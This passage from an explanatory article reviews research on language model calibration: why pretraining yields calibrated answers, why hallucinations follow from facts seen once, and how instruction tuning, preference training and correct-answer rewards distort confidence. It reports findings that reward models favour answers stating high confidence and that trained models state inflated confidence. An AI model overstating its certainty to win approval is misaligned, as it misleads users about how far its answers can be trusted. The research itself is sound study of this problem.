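They tested it on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two datasets contain mathematics problems: GSM8K, at primary-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level. The other two, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contain factual questions, and those in SimpleQA were picked because they were hard for OpenAI's models. Each prompt included five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought, meaning written-out reasoning before the answer. Only the mathematics problems came with chains of thought.

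Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question, using up to 10,000 questions per dataset. They grouped the responses with string matching or another language model, and measured miscalibration with a smoothed version of ECE. They ran more than 650 such evaluations, including some on instruction-tuned models, which were often overconfident.

| How the base model answered | Calibration |
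|---|---|
| Word or phrase | good in nearly all cases, on all four datasets |
| Full sentence | good in nearly all cases, on all four datasets |
| Chain of thought (mathematics only) | poor, with confidence too low |

Full-sentence answers did about as well as single-word answers. This is important for the theory because it means that the total probability of all the wordings of an answer was calibrated even when there were many wordings.

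Model size made little difference to calibration. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and among base models without chains of thought, calibration error didn't correlate with accuracy. In the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues, however, larger models were better calibrated, possibly because multiple-choice questions also require the model to match its answer to a letter, which small models may do badly.

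With chains of thought, the models were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but its frequency was well below 100%. Suppose 35 of 50 worked solutions reach the right number and the other 15 reach various wrong numbers. The right number is then by far the most common answer, with a frequency of 70%. If most questions are like this, answers with 70% confidence are right nearly every time.

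Such a model could lower its loss by putting more probability on its most common answer. But when a problem takes several steps, the model can't predict that answer until it has worked through them, so it can't raise the answer's probability from the first token. Even at the end of a solution, it can't determine from the number it has reached alone whether most other solutions would have reached the same one. The extra computation that makes chains of thought useful therefore breaks the condition for calibration. Base models were calibrated on these same datasets when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself isn't the cause.

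Nakkiran and colleagues also measured the condition directly. For each of five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model, they trained a small add-on to output the distribution of the model's own answers immediately after a GSM8K question. When the model used a chain of thought, the add-on had to give the distribution of final numbers without the reasoning. They then compared the add-on's error, measured by KL divergence, with the original model's calibration error.

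Models were well calibrated when their add-ons predicted the answers well. The add-ons' prediction error and the models' calibration error were both high in the chain-of-thought cases, and also for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The smallest model's result suggests that the condition can fail for reasons other than chains of thought. But the comparison has only 15 points, from one model family and one dataset, and much of the pattern comes from the difference between the chain-of-thought cases and the rest.

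These results are about answer frequency. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether pretraining also calibrates the confidence a model states in words. Measurements have found stated confidence only loosely linked to token probability, so there is little reason to assume that it does.

### Calibration to text and calibration to truth

The theory predicts that a model's probabilities will match the text it has learned from. On trivia questions this is nearly the same as matching the truth, because most of what people write about the capital of Australia, for example, is correct. On other subjects, a model can match the text and still be miscalibrated about the truth. For example, 70% of writers might repeat a popular misconception on each of 100 questions, while 30% give the right answer. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly is calibrated to the text, but its most common answer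 to each question has a confidence of 70% and is always wrong.

TruthfulQA is a dataset of questions about common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to behave differently from the four datasets they used, because it doesn't resemble the pretraining text in the way their argument requires. But Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the options. They could both be right, because a model's probabilities depend on the whole prompt, and a numbered question with lettered options may resemble exam papers and answer keys, which are more reliable than conversation. Neither paper tests this explanation.

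Calibration over a whole corpus also doesn't guarantee calibration on each part of it. A model that is ten points overconfident on trivia and ten points underconfident on mathematics could be perfectly calibrated on an equal mixture of the two. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should remove such errors if the model can recognise which kind of question it faces, because it can then learn a separate correction for each kind. Their four datasets are easy to tell apart, but the argument doesn't apply to groups of questions that a model can't distinguish.

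### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a calibrated model must generate hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, at some minimum rate even if all of its training text is true. Removing misconceptions from the corpus would therefore not eliminate hallucinations.

The result applies to arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. Suppose a corpus consists of a million posts like this, each truthfully reporting one lunch. 800,000 of them report a lunch that at least one other post also mentions, and the remaining 200,000 report lunches that appear nowhere else.

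How often would a new post by the same writers report a lunch that isn't in the corpus? About 20% of the time. To see why, take any post out of the corpus and treat it as the new one. In 20% of cases, none of the remaining posts mentions the same lunch. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. For a fact that makes up a share p of all posts, the chance that n posts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected share of new posts with unseen facts is

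Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ.

The expected share of posts whose fact appears exactly once is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same for rare facts.

A calibrated model has to match this share, so about 20% of the lunches it writes about must be absent from its corpus. Nothing in the corpus distinguishes the absent lunches that took place from those that did not, and far more combinations of person, dish, place and day never occurred than did. Nearly all of the 20% will therefore be false.

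Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, is

rate of false statements ≥ share of training facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

Miscalibration here is how far the model's probabilities for statements differ from the average frequency, in the text, of the statements it rates about equally likely. If there are a million possible false lunches for every true one, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 19% of its lunches wrong, and a model with a miscalibration of 0.05 would get at least 14% wrong.

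The bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, although a weaker version allows some variation. The assumption fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, because a model could learn their habits and guess correctly. Kalai and Vempala also show that no general bound can be much better. A crude model that picks a random fact from the corpus 80% of the time, and a random unseen statement otherwise, would be nearly calibrated and wrong at most 20% of the time.

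The argument doesn't cover every kind of hallucination. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, on publishers' pages, CVs and indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may cause these errors. The bound also doesn't apply to arithmetic, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. They point out that a corpus taken from most of the web may still contain many facts only once, because developers remove duplicates and documents such as minutes of public meetings are full of details nobody repeats.

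### Adding questions and "I don't know"

The 2024 proof applies to a model that writes without a prompt and never declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues removed both restrictions in 2025 with a more general argument that connects generating valid text to recognising it.

Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, with the same frequencies as in the training data, and half are errors, picked evenly from all E possible errors. A language model can take this test if we accept every text to which it gives a probability above 1/E and reject the rest. Then

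rate of errors in the model's own output ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid texts and δ is the miscalibration from the rescaling argument, measured at the threshold 1/E.

Each half of the test counts equally, so twice the error rate is the share of valid text that the model rejects plus the share of possible errors that it accepts.

- The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/E, so the share of possible errors it accepts is no larger than the probability it gives them.
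- The share of valid text that it rejects is at most δ more than the share of its own output that falls below the threshold. That output consists of errors and valid texts, and the valid texts can contribute at most V/E, since each has a probability of at most 1/E.

Adding these together gives the formula.

If a person's birthday isn't in the training data, the best a model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and its error rate on the test is one half. With δ at zero, the formula then gives a generation error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model actually names a wrong date 364 times out of 365, just above this bound.

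For a whole set of such questions, the minimum error rate is again close to the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. This share counts examples, not distinct facts. If six of ten training examples are about Einstein's birthday, two are about a second person's, and two are about the birthdays of two other people, one each, the share is 2/10, even though half of the four birthdays appear only once. Einstein's birthday also counts for more in the error rate, because questions about him come up more often.

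If 20% of 100 million training examples are about birthdays that appear only once, the theorem implies that a calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of about 20%, so the bound could be raised only slightly. They expect higher rates if the training text contains errors.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else, but it wouldn't be calibrated to the text. Suppose the writers in the birthday example always give a date, and a model gives the right date for the birthdays it has seen more than once but says "I don't know" for the other 20%. All of the model's output is above the threshold, but only 80% of the text is, so δ is 0.2. Subtracting δ from the 20% leaves a bound of zero, which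 is consistent with the model making no errors.

Cross-entropy heavily penalises a model for abstaining when the training text gives an answer. If the text gives a birthday the model has not seen, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the dates has a loss of ln 365 = 5.9. A model that puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% over the dates has a loss of ln 36,500 = 10.5. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to abstain only about as often as the writers of its training text do, so Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as "inevitable only for base models". Further training can reduce hallucinations if it makes the model somewhat less calibrated to the text.

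The reply is convincing as far as it goes, but the word "calibrated" can make the result sound more discouraging than it is. If asked many times for an unseen birthday, the model would name many different dates. Even its most common answer would be infrequent and almost always wrong, as calibration requires. A developer could therefore identify these guesses by sampling several answers and withhold those with low frequency, without further training. The false statements come from showing users a single sample as if it were the model's answer, which omits the information about uncertainty in the distribution.

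### Errors that build up over long texts

Birthdays and trivia answers take only a few tokens, but over longer texts base models become miscalibrated, as the entropy of what they write rises above their loss on human text. This means they are underconfident, and their writing tends to become incoherent. Cao and colleagues measured the rise in entropy by having models from four families continue Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples of each.

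Cao and colleagues explain the weak effect of scale with a simple model based on the share of items that appear only once in training, which also sets the minimum rate of falsehoods. They assume that generation goes well until the language model produces a token that appeared only once in training. Training then provided too little data on what should follow, and the output goes wrong. The chance of this at each step is about equal to the share of training tokens that appear once.

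The share of training tokens seen only once shrinks with more data, at a rate that depends on how common rare items are. In many kinds of text, the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/r^α. With m training tokens, the share seen once is then proportional to m^(1/α − 1). Cao and colleagues estimated α for each dataset and used it to predict this exponent. They compared the prediction with the exponent they measured across models of different sizes, assuming that developers increase data and model size together.

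| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Measured, Llama 2 and Pythia | Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Short stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

At an exponent of −0.33, a thousand times as much data cuts the error by a factor of ten, and an exponent of zero means more data doesn't help. The predictions match the contrast between prose and code, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets can't establish the relationship. The newer model families did somewhat better than the older ones. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families' developers added a late stage of training on less varied, higher-quality text, but most of those developers haven't published the details.

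Developers suppress unlikely tokens during generation, for example by lowering the temperature, which shifts probability towards the likelier tokens at each step. In the experiments, this lowered the entropy but raised the loss on human text, and instruction tuning had the same effects. The adjusted model is less likely to drift into incoherent text, but it gives too little probability to unusual things that people do write.

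Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure adjusts the probability of each possible next token according to the entropy of the text that would follow it. Given accurate predictions of that entropy, the procedure removes the miscalibration without raising the loss. It isn't practical, because it needs a separate predictor for every position in the text and every token in the vocabulary. Like the correction for answers about Australia, it depends on estimating what the model has yet to write.

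## How preference training erodes calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training in two plots, both based on the same subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each plot groups the answer options A to D by the probability GPT-4 gave them and shows how often the options in each group were right. Probability and accuracy nearly match for the base model but not for the post-trained model. According to the caption, post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

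Post-training made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable, but it didn't make the model worse at answering questions. The base and post-trained models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions from the exams OpenAI used. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and post-training improved it greatly.

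We can't tell from the plots which part of post-training damaged calibration. Besides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), OpenAI used example responses and extra rewards from classifiers that checked, for instance, whether the model refused harmful requests in the right style. But what RLHF optimises gives a general reason to expect it to damage calibration.

### Why the optimum is no longer a forecast

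RLHF starts with people comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score r. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual loss for one pair as

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This loss is again the log score, which is strictly proper. The value of σ is the reward model's probability that a person will prefer the first response, so a reward advantage of 1 means a forecast of 73%. The loss therefore trains the reward model to forecast people's preferences rather than the truth.

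The language model then learns to produce responses with high rewards. To stop it from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the model they started with. If b(y) is the starting model's probability of response y and q(y) is the new model's, training maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / b(y)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

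q*(y) = b(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that these probabilities add up to 1. Substituting b(y) = Z q*(y) exp(−r(y)/β) into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / q*(y)].

The first term doesn't depend on q. The sum in the second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q = q*. The best model is therefore q*, the starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to 1. The same inequality makes the log score strictly proper, but here the target is q* instead of the frequencies in the data.

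Suppose a model assigns calibrated probabilities of 70% and 30% to two possible answers. The first answer has a reward advantage of 1, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the first answer's odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, by exp(1/0.5) = 7.39. The new odds are 17.2 to 1, which is a probability of 94.5%. If the reward adds no information about which answer is true, the first answer will still be right in only 70% of such cases.

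The increase might be justified if the raters had checked the facts, since Bayes' rule also updates a belief on new evidence by multiplying its odds by a factor. If the reward advantage of 1 represented the verdict of one rater who picks the right answer 73% of the time, the correct factor would be 0.73/0.27 = 2.7, and the probability should rise to 86%. With β = 0.5, the factor is the square of that, as if two independent raters had agreed. But developers choose β to get good responses out of the model, so the factor need not match the strength of the evidence. Much of what raters like, such as a clear layout or a friendly tone, is also not evidence about the answer.

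Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Leng and colleagues give its implicit reward as r(y) = β ln [q(y)/b(y)]. Solving for q(y) gives q(y) = b(y) exp(r(y)/β), so the formula applies to DPO too.

A probability of 94.5% is sensible as a way of choosing answers. A quiz contestant who is 70% sure of an answer gives it every time, rather than switching to the other one in three cases out of ten. How often the contestant gives an answer is therefore different from how sure they are of it. In a base model the two roughly coincide because cross-entropy rewards matching frequencies, but reward maximisation makes them diverge. A poor calibration plot after RLHF therefore shows that the model's token probabilities no longer express its uncertainty, but doesn't prove that the model has lost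 that information.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that reweighting a calibrated model's most common answer can't lower its cross-entropy. They call this kind of reweighting exponential tilting, and it has the same form as multiplying by exp(r/β). Preference training uses factors that raise the reward. If it multiplies the top answer's odds by 7.39 across a calibrated set of questions, dividing those odds by 7.39 would lower the cross-entropy, so the trained model can't be calibrated.

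### When one temperature repairs the damage

Kadavath and colleagues had already found in 2022 that Anthropic's RLHF-trained models looked badly calibrated, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem. A temperature T divides the logarithm of the odds by T. Preference training adds to the same quantity:

new log-odds = old log-odds + (reward advantage)/β.

A single temperature can undo the change preference training makes to the log-odds on every question only if that change is always the same multiple of the original log-odds. For T = 2.5, the multiple must be 1.5.

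This nearly happens in a plausible case. Suppose the reward for each answer is the chance that it is right, and the reward model estimates this chance no better than the starting model does. If the starting model gives the more likely of two answers a probability p, its reward advantage is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. With β = 0.5, the probabilities change as follows.

| Starting model (calibrated) | After preference training | After a temperature of 2 |
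|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 60% |
| 70% | 84% | 70% |
| 90% | 98% | 87% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 96% |

For moderate probabilities, 2p − 1 is close to half the log-odds, so preference training roughly doubles the log-odds and a temperature of 2 reverses the change. Near 100%, the reward advantage levels off while the log-odds keep growing, so the same temperature corrects too much. With β = 1/3, the best temperature for moderate probabilities would be about 2.5. This shows how a single temperature could correct most of the miscalibration, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's reward models worked this way.

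Temperature scaling can't repair calibration when the reward depends on something other than the chance of being right. Suppose one answer to each question sounds more authoritative, and this always earns a reward advantage of 1. Training raises that answer's probability from 70% to 94.5% on one question, and from 30% to 76% on another. A temperature of 3.36 restores the first to 70% but only lowers the second to 58%. No temperature can bring the second below 50%, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number never changes which answer is more likely.

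Even a more flexible relabelling can't recover information that the reward has obscured. A question whose probability rose from 70% to 94.5% looks the same as one that started at 94.5% and had no reward difference. If the two kinds are equally common, the best single label for both is about 82%. That label is calibrated, but the model's probabilities no longer separate the safer answers from the riskier ones. Preference training has therefore reduced informativeness as well as calibration.

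A developer who still has the base model can use it to try to recover the calibration lost in preference training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pretrained model to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing any parameters. According to the paper, better calibration may also lead people to trust answers that can still be wrong.

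### Reward models that prefer confident wording

If reward models favour answers that merely sound sure, preference training should also inflate stated confidence. Leng and colleagues tested this with RewardBench, a dataset that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then appended a random score to each response, drawn from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low confidence. The scores therefore carried no information about the quality of the responses.

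When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the response was the better or the worse one. When the worse response had a high score and the better one a low score, the models preferred the worse response much more often than they did without scores. The two main examples were ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model for RLHF, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, whose DPO training gives it an implicit reward.

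Results are less clear when language models are compared before and after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the trained models mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale, while the same models before training used a wider range. Leng and colleagues conclude that training with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, makes calibration worse. But when Llama3-8B answered directly, without a chain of thought, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell on four of the six tests.

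| Test | ECE before PPO | ECE after PPO | Accuracy + ECE before | Accuracy + ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.966 | 0.979 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.926 | 0.937 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.873 | 0.890 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.911 | 0.912 |

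The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, help explain this. Adding a model's ECE to its accuracy gives its average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, and an upper limit on it otherwise. By this estimate, PPO raised stated confidence slightly on all six tests. On four of them accuracy rose by more, which narrowed the gap between the two. The results fit the idea that reward models push confidence up, but the more important finding is that these models already stated very high confidence before any preference training.

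Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. PPO-M retrains the reward model on copies of the preference data with random confidence scores attached. The new loss teaches it to prefer a high score on the better response and a low score on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its output. It removes the stated confidence from the response, obtains a reward r for what remains, and then uses

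adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r̄ is a running average of past rewards and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 above the average gains another point if the model stated full confidence and loses a point if it stated none. For an answer 1 below the average, the effects are reversed.

Both repairs lowered the ECE of Llama3-8B's direct answers on all six tests. On CommonsenseQA, it fell from 0.173 with ordinary PPO to 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C. On TruthfulQA, it fell from 0.425 to 0.399 and 0.349, respectively. The repairs did little harm to general quality. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the model scored 7.34 before preference training, 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

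The confidence became less inflated but not much more informative. With either repair, AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.61 on these six tests, which is close to chance. On GSM8K, where only about one in ten of the model's direct answers was correct, ECE was still at least 0.80.

PPO-C also isn't a proper scoring rule. Its adjustment is linear in s, like the improper linear score, so a model maximising its average reward should state full confidence when it expects an above-average reward and zero otherwise, never an intermediate value such as 70%. Zero confidence makes the adjusted reward exactly r̄, so a model can secure the average reward with an answer of any quality. The method improved calibration in these experiments because it countered strong overconfidence, but with longer training, nothing in the formula would stop the confidence at the right level.

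The same idea applied to DPO produced larger gains. Leng and colleagues further trained a DPO-trained Mistral-7B with CDPO, which adds PPO-M's confidence comparisons to the DPO loss. For direct answers on CommonsenseQA, ECE dropped from 0.177 to 0.051, but further DPO on the same data without the comparisons had already lowered it to 0.116, so only about half of the improvement came from the comparisons. The gain in informativeness was clearest with chains of thought. On GSM8K, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72, compared with 0.60 after the extra DPO alone. In one test, direct answers on SciQ, ECE worsened slightly from 0.085 to 0.097.

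### Preference collapse in multiple-choice answers

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, offer a different explanation, preference collapse, which concerns token probabilities. After preference training, a model often gives the preferred response a higher probability than the share of people who prefer it. If 73% of people prefer one of two responses and the starting model found both equally likely, the formula for q* gives the preferred one a probability of 88% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1.

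Preference data consists mostly of whole responses to requests, not answers to multiple-choice questions. Xiao and colleagues argue that preference collapse carries over to these questions anyway, so the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct. The multiple-choice results are consistent with this, but they don't separate the effect of collapse from the other effects of preference training.

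Xiao and colleagues tested repairs on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They describe Vicuna-7B as trained with RLHF and the other three as trained with DPO. The four aren't typical, because they were chosen for their notably poor calibration. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used a version from the Tulu project because Meta's own was already fairly well calibrated.

The main fix proposed by Xiao and colleagues, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the loss −ln q(right letter). This is ordinary cross-entropy, or the log score applied to the event that an option is right. They attribute the improvement to knowledge of the subject, which they say reduces overconfidence in wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that CFT restores the kind of loss that originally produced calibration, with the right answers as the data. A second version,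 RCFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions and adds a penalty for calibration error.

The table gives the ECE of the chosen answer on 2,000 further questions from the same three datasets.

| Model | After preference training | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
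| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |

Temperature scaling removed 42% to 60% of the error, which suggests that a single temperature can undo only part of the damage. CFT removed more of the error on all four models and raised accuracy by one to four percentage points. Win rates on tests of general response quality changed little.

CFT's advantage is less consistent on other measures and datasets. Temperature scaling beat CFT for every model on class-wise ECE, which covers the probabilities of all four options instead of only the chosen one (for the Tulu model, 0.034 against 0.058). On ARC-Challenge, a science test outside the training data, CFT was far better for Olmo (0.023 against 0.116) and Mistral. The two methods were about equal for the Tulu model, and temperature scaling was better for Vicuna. CFT also needs several thousand questions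 with known answers, and it has only been shown to work on questions with single-letter answers.

RCFT raised the Tulu model's accuracy on the three training datasets from 62% to 83%, but on ARC-Challenge it scored 80%, the same as CFT. Xiao and colleagues explain RCFT's higher calibration error with a theory of two regimes. They define a target model as the most accurate model that is perfectly calibrated, and argue that any more accurate model can't be.

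A model that is right 83% of the time could keep its answers and give each one a confidence of 83%. Those confidences would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The limit on a calibrated model's accuracy can therefore only come from what a particular network can represent or learn, not from a general conflict between accuracy and calibration.

### Which stage does the damage

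Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune the base model on example instructions and responses, a step known as instruction tuning. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* that this step causes most of the damage to calibration and that RLHF adds little more.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on two datasets of equal size. One came from Alpaca, whose instructions and responses an OpenAI model generated, and the other from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They measured token-probability calibration on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia passages and on MMLU. Training on Alpaca harmed calibration more. After one pass through the OpenAssistant data, calibration on MMLU was better than the base model's, but it then quickly got worse. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the variety of the data matters, since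 Alpaca's responses were much more alike.

Instruction tuning can harm calibration even though its loss, cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule. When Zhu and colleagues made three training passes over a small dataset, calibration usually worsened with each pass. This looks like the overfitting that made Guo's image classifiers overconfident. Their results with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged, support this reading, since the extra passes often changed ECE by only about 0.001.

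Zhu and colleagues then ran RLHF on the model they had tuned on Alpaca, and its ECE didn't rise noticeably during three further passes. This is weak evidence that RLHF doesn't harm calibration, because the model was already badly calibrated and they used LoRA to save computing power. Their instruction-tuning results had shown that LoRA protects calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the base model Mistral-7B with an instruction-tuned version and a version that was instruction-tuned and then trained with DPO. The DPO model's answer frequencies were badly miscalibrated, while the other two models were better calibrated. Their theory predicts this, because only the DPO step used a loss that isn't proper for the text. Across the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, many of the instruction-tuned models they tested were miscalibrated, usually through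 overconfidence. That wider comparison can't separate the effects of the training stages, because "instruction-tuned" there covers the developers' finished models, most of which had also gone through other kinds of training.

| Study | Starting model | Kind of confidence | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | token probability | clearly worse, except with LoRA | no clear further change (RLHF with LoRA) |
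| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B | answer frequency | better than after DPO | much worse (DPO) |
| Leng and colleagues | Llama3-8B | stated confidence | already very overconfident | slightly higher confidence, ECE mixed (PPO) |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different models, training methods and kinds of confidence, and each stage damages calibration in its own way. Instruction tuning harms calibration when the model overfits a small or uniform dataset, which developers can avoid with more varied data, fewer passes or a lighter training method. Preference training changes which model is optimal, so better data or earlier stopping would limit the problem but not remove it. Nakkiran's explanation is therefore stronger for token probabilities and answer frequencies, although a single model lineage is weak evidence about how much of the damage each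 stage usually causes.

Preference training doesn't always leave a model overconfident. The post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested with chains of thought were underconfident on GSM8K, as the base models had been, but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2.

Some of the apparent damage may come from how researchers measure calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that studies have tested instruction-tuned models in the chat format, where a model answers a user's message as an assistant. Such models often begin with a word like "Certainly", and earlier work found that their first-token probabilities poorly match their accuracy. If a researcher reads the probabilities of A to D when the model was about to write "Sure", those probabilities are a poor measure of its confidence. The paper therefore examines whether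 these models are miscalibrated in themselves or only when they follow the chat format. Xiao and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the model to answer with a single letter and rescaling the probabilities of the four letters to add up to 1. The problem also can't explain the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, who counted the meanings of complete answers.

### Is stated confidence a way around the problem?

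If token probabilities no longer reflect a model's uncertainty after RLHF, the model might still be able to report it in words. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that in RLHF-trained models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the probabilities of the answers. This fits the distinction between how often a model gives an answer and how sure it is, since a model may give the same answer every time and still state 70% confidence in it.

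But preference training also changes the confidence a model states in its answers, such as "70%". If reward models give higher scores to answers that state higher confidence, as Leng and colleagues found, training will raise stated confidence too. Whether stated confidence or token probabilities lose more calibration depends on the rewards and on what the model wrote before preference training, so the result may differ between models.

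Results from 2025 and 2026 confirm that the 2023 finding doesn't always hold. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, stated confidence was more inflated than token probability, and in the model that Damani and colleagues trained with rewards for correct answers alone, only token probability helped tell right answers from wrong ones. Neither result directly repeats the 2023 experiment, since the first comes from unusually hard questions and the second from a different kind of reward. They don't show how a leading commercial model of 2026 would do on the original questions, but a developer can't assume that asking for a percentage avoids the damage to calibration.

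## Why rewards for correct answers alone produce overconfidence

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, learn mathematics and programming from a simpler reward than human preference. A grader compares the final answer with a known one and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, and Damani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning used it. The behavior that maximizes this reward is even further from calibrated forecasting than the behavior that preference training rewards most, although the grader gives no credit for a friendly tone or a confident manner.

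### The reward is a linear score

Suppose a question has three plausible answers. Among questions that look the same to the model, answer A is right 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. If the model gives these answers with probabilities a, b and c, its average reward is

0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c.

Each percentage point of probability moved from B to A adds 0.002 to this average, no matter how probable A already is, so the best policy is to answer A every time.

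| Probabilities of A, B and C | Average reward (higher is better) | Average cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 | 1.03 |
| 80%, 12%, 8% | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | infinite |

The average reward on a question is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. This is the linear score, which is improper because it rewards exaggerated confidence.

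The usual training methods approach this optimum gradually. On average, they change each answer's logit in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Starting from 50%, 30% and 20%, the average reward is 0.38, so the changes are proportional to 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.38) = 0.06 for A, −0.024 for B and −0.036 for C. At 80%, 12% and 8%, the corresponding value for A is still 0.038, and it approaches zero only as A's probability approaches 100%.

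A KL penalty like the one in preference training would stop this process early. With β = 0.1 and each answer's chance of being right as its reward, the optimal probabilities would be about 91%, 7% and 2%. Damani and colleagues followed other recent work on reasoning in using no such penalty, so nothing in their objective limited the process.

A model that always answers A is right 50% of the time, compared with 38% for one that spreads its answers, without having learned anything new about the subject. But its answer frequency is now 100%, so it is overconfident by 50 points. On easier questions, the same change can improve calibration. For example, base models using a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K, and concentrating probability on their most common answers would reduce that underconfidence.

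Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe this loss of variety as a commonly documented failure of training with right-or-wrong rewards. Their example is a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who may have appendicitis or a kidney stone. A doctor would want to hear about both, but a model trained to give the single best answer may keep repeating one of them. The loss of variety is often incomplete. When Puri and colleagues sampled three diagnoses per patient from a model trained this way, about 62% of the answers in each set were distinct on average, compared with 33% if all three had always agreed.

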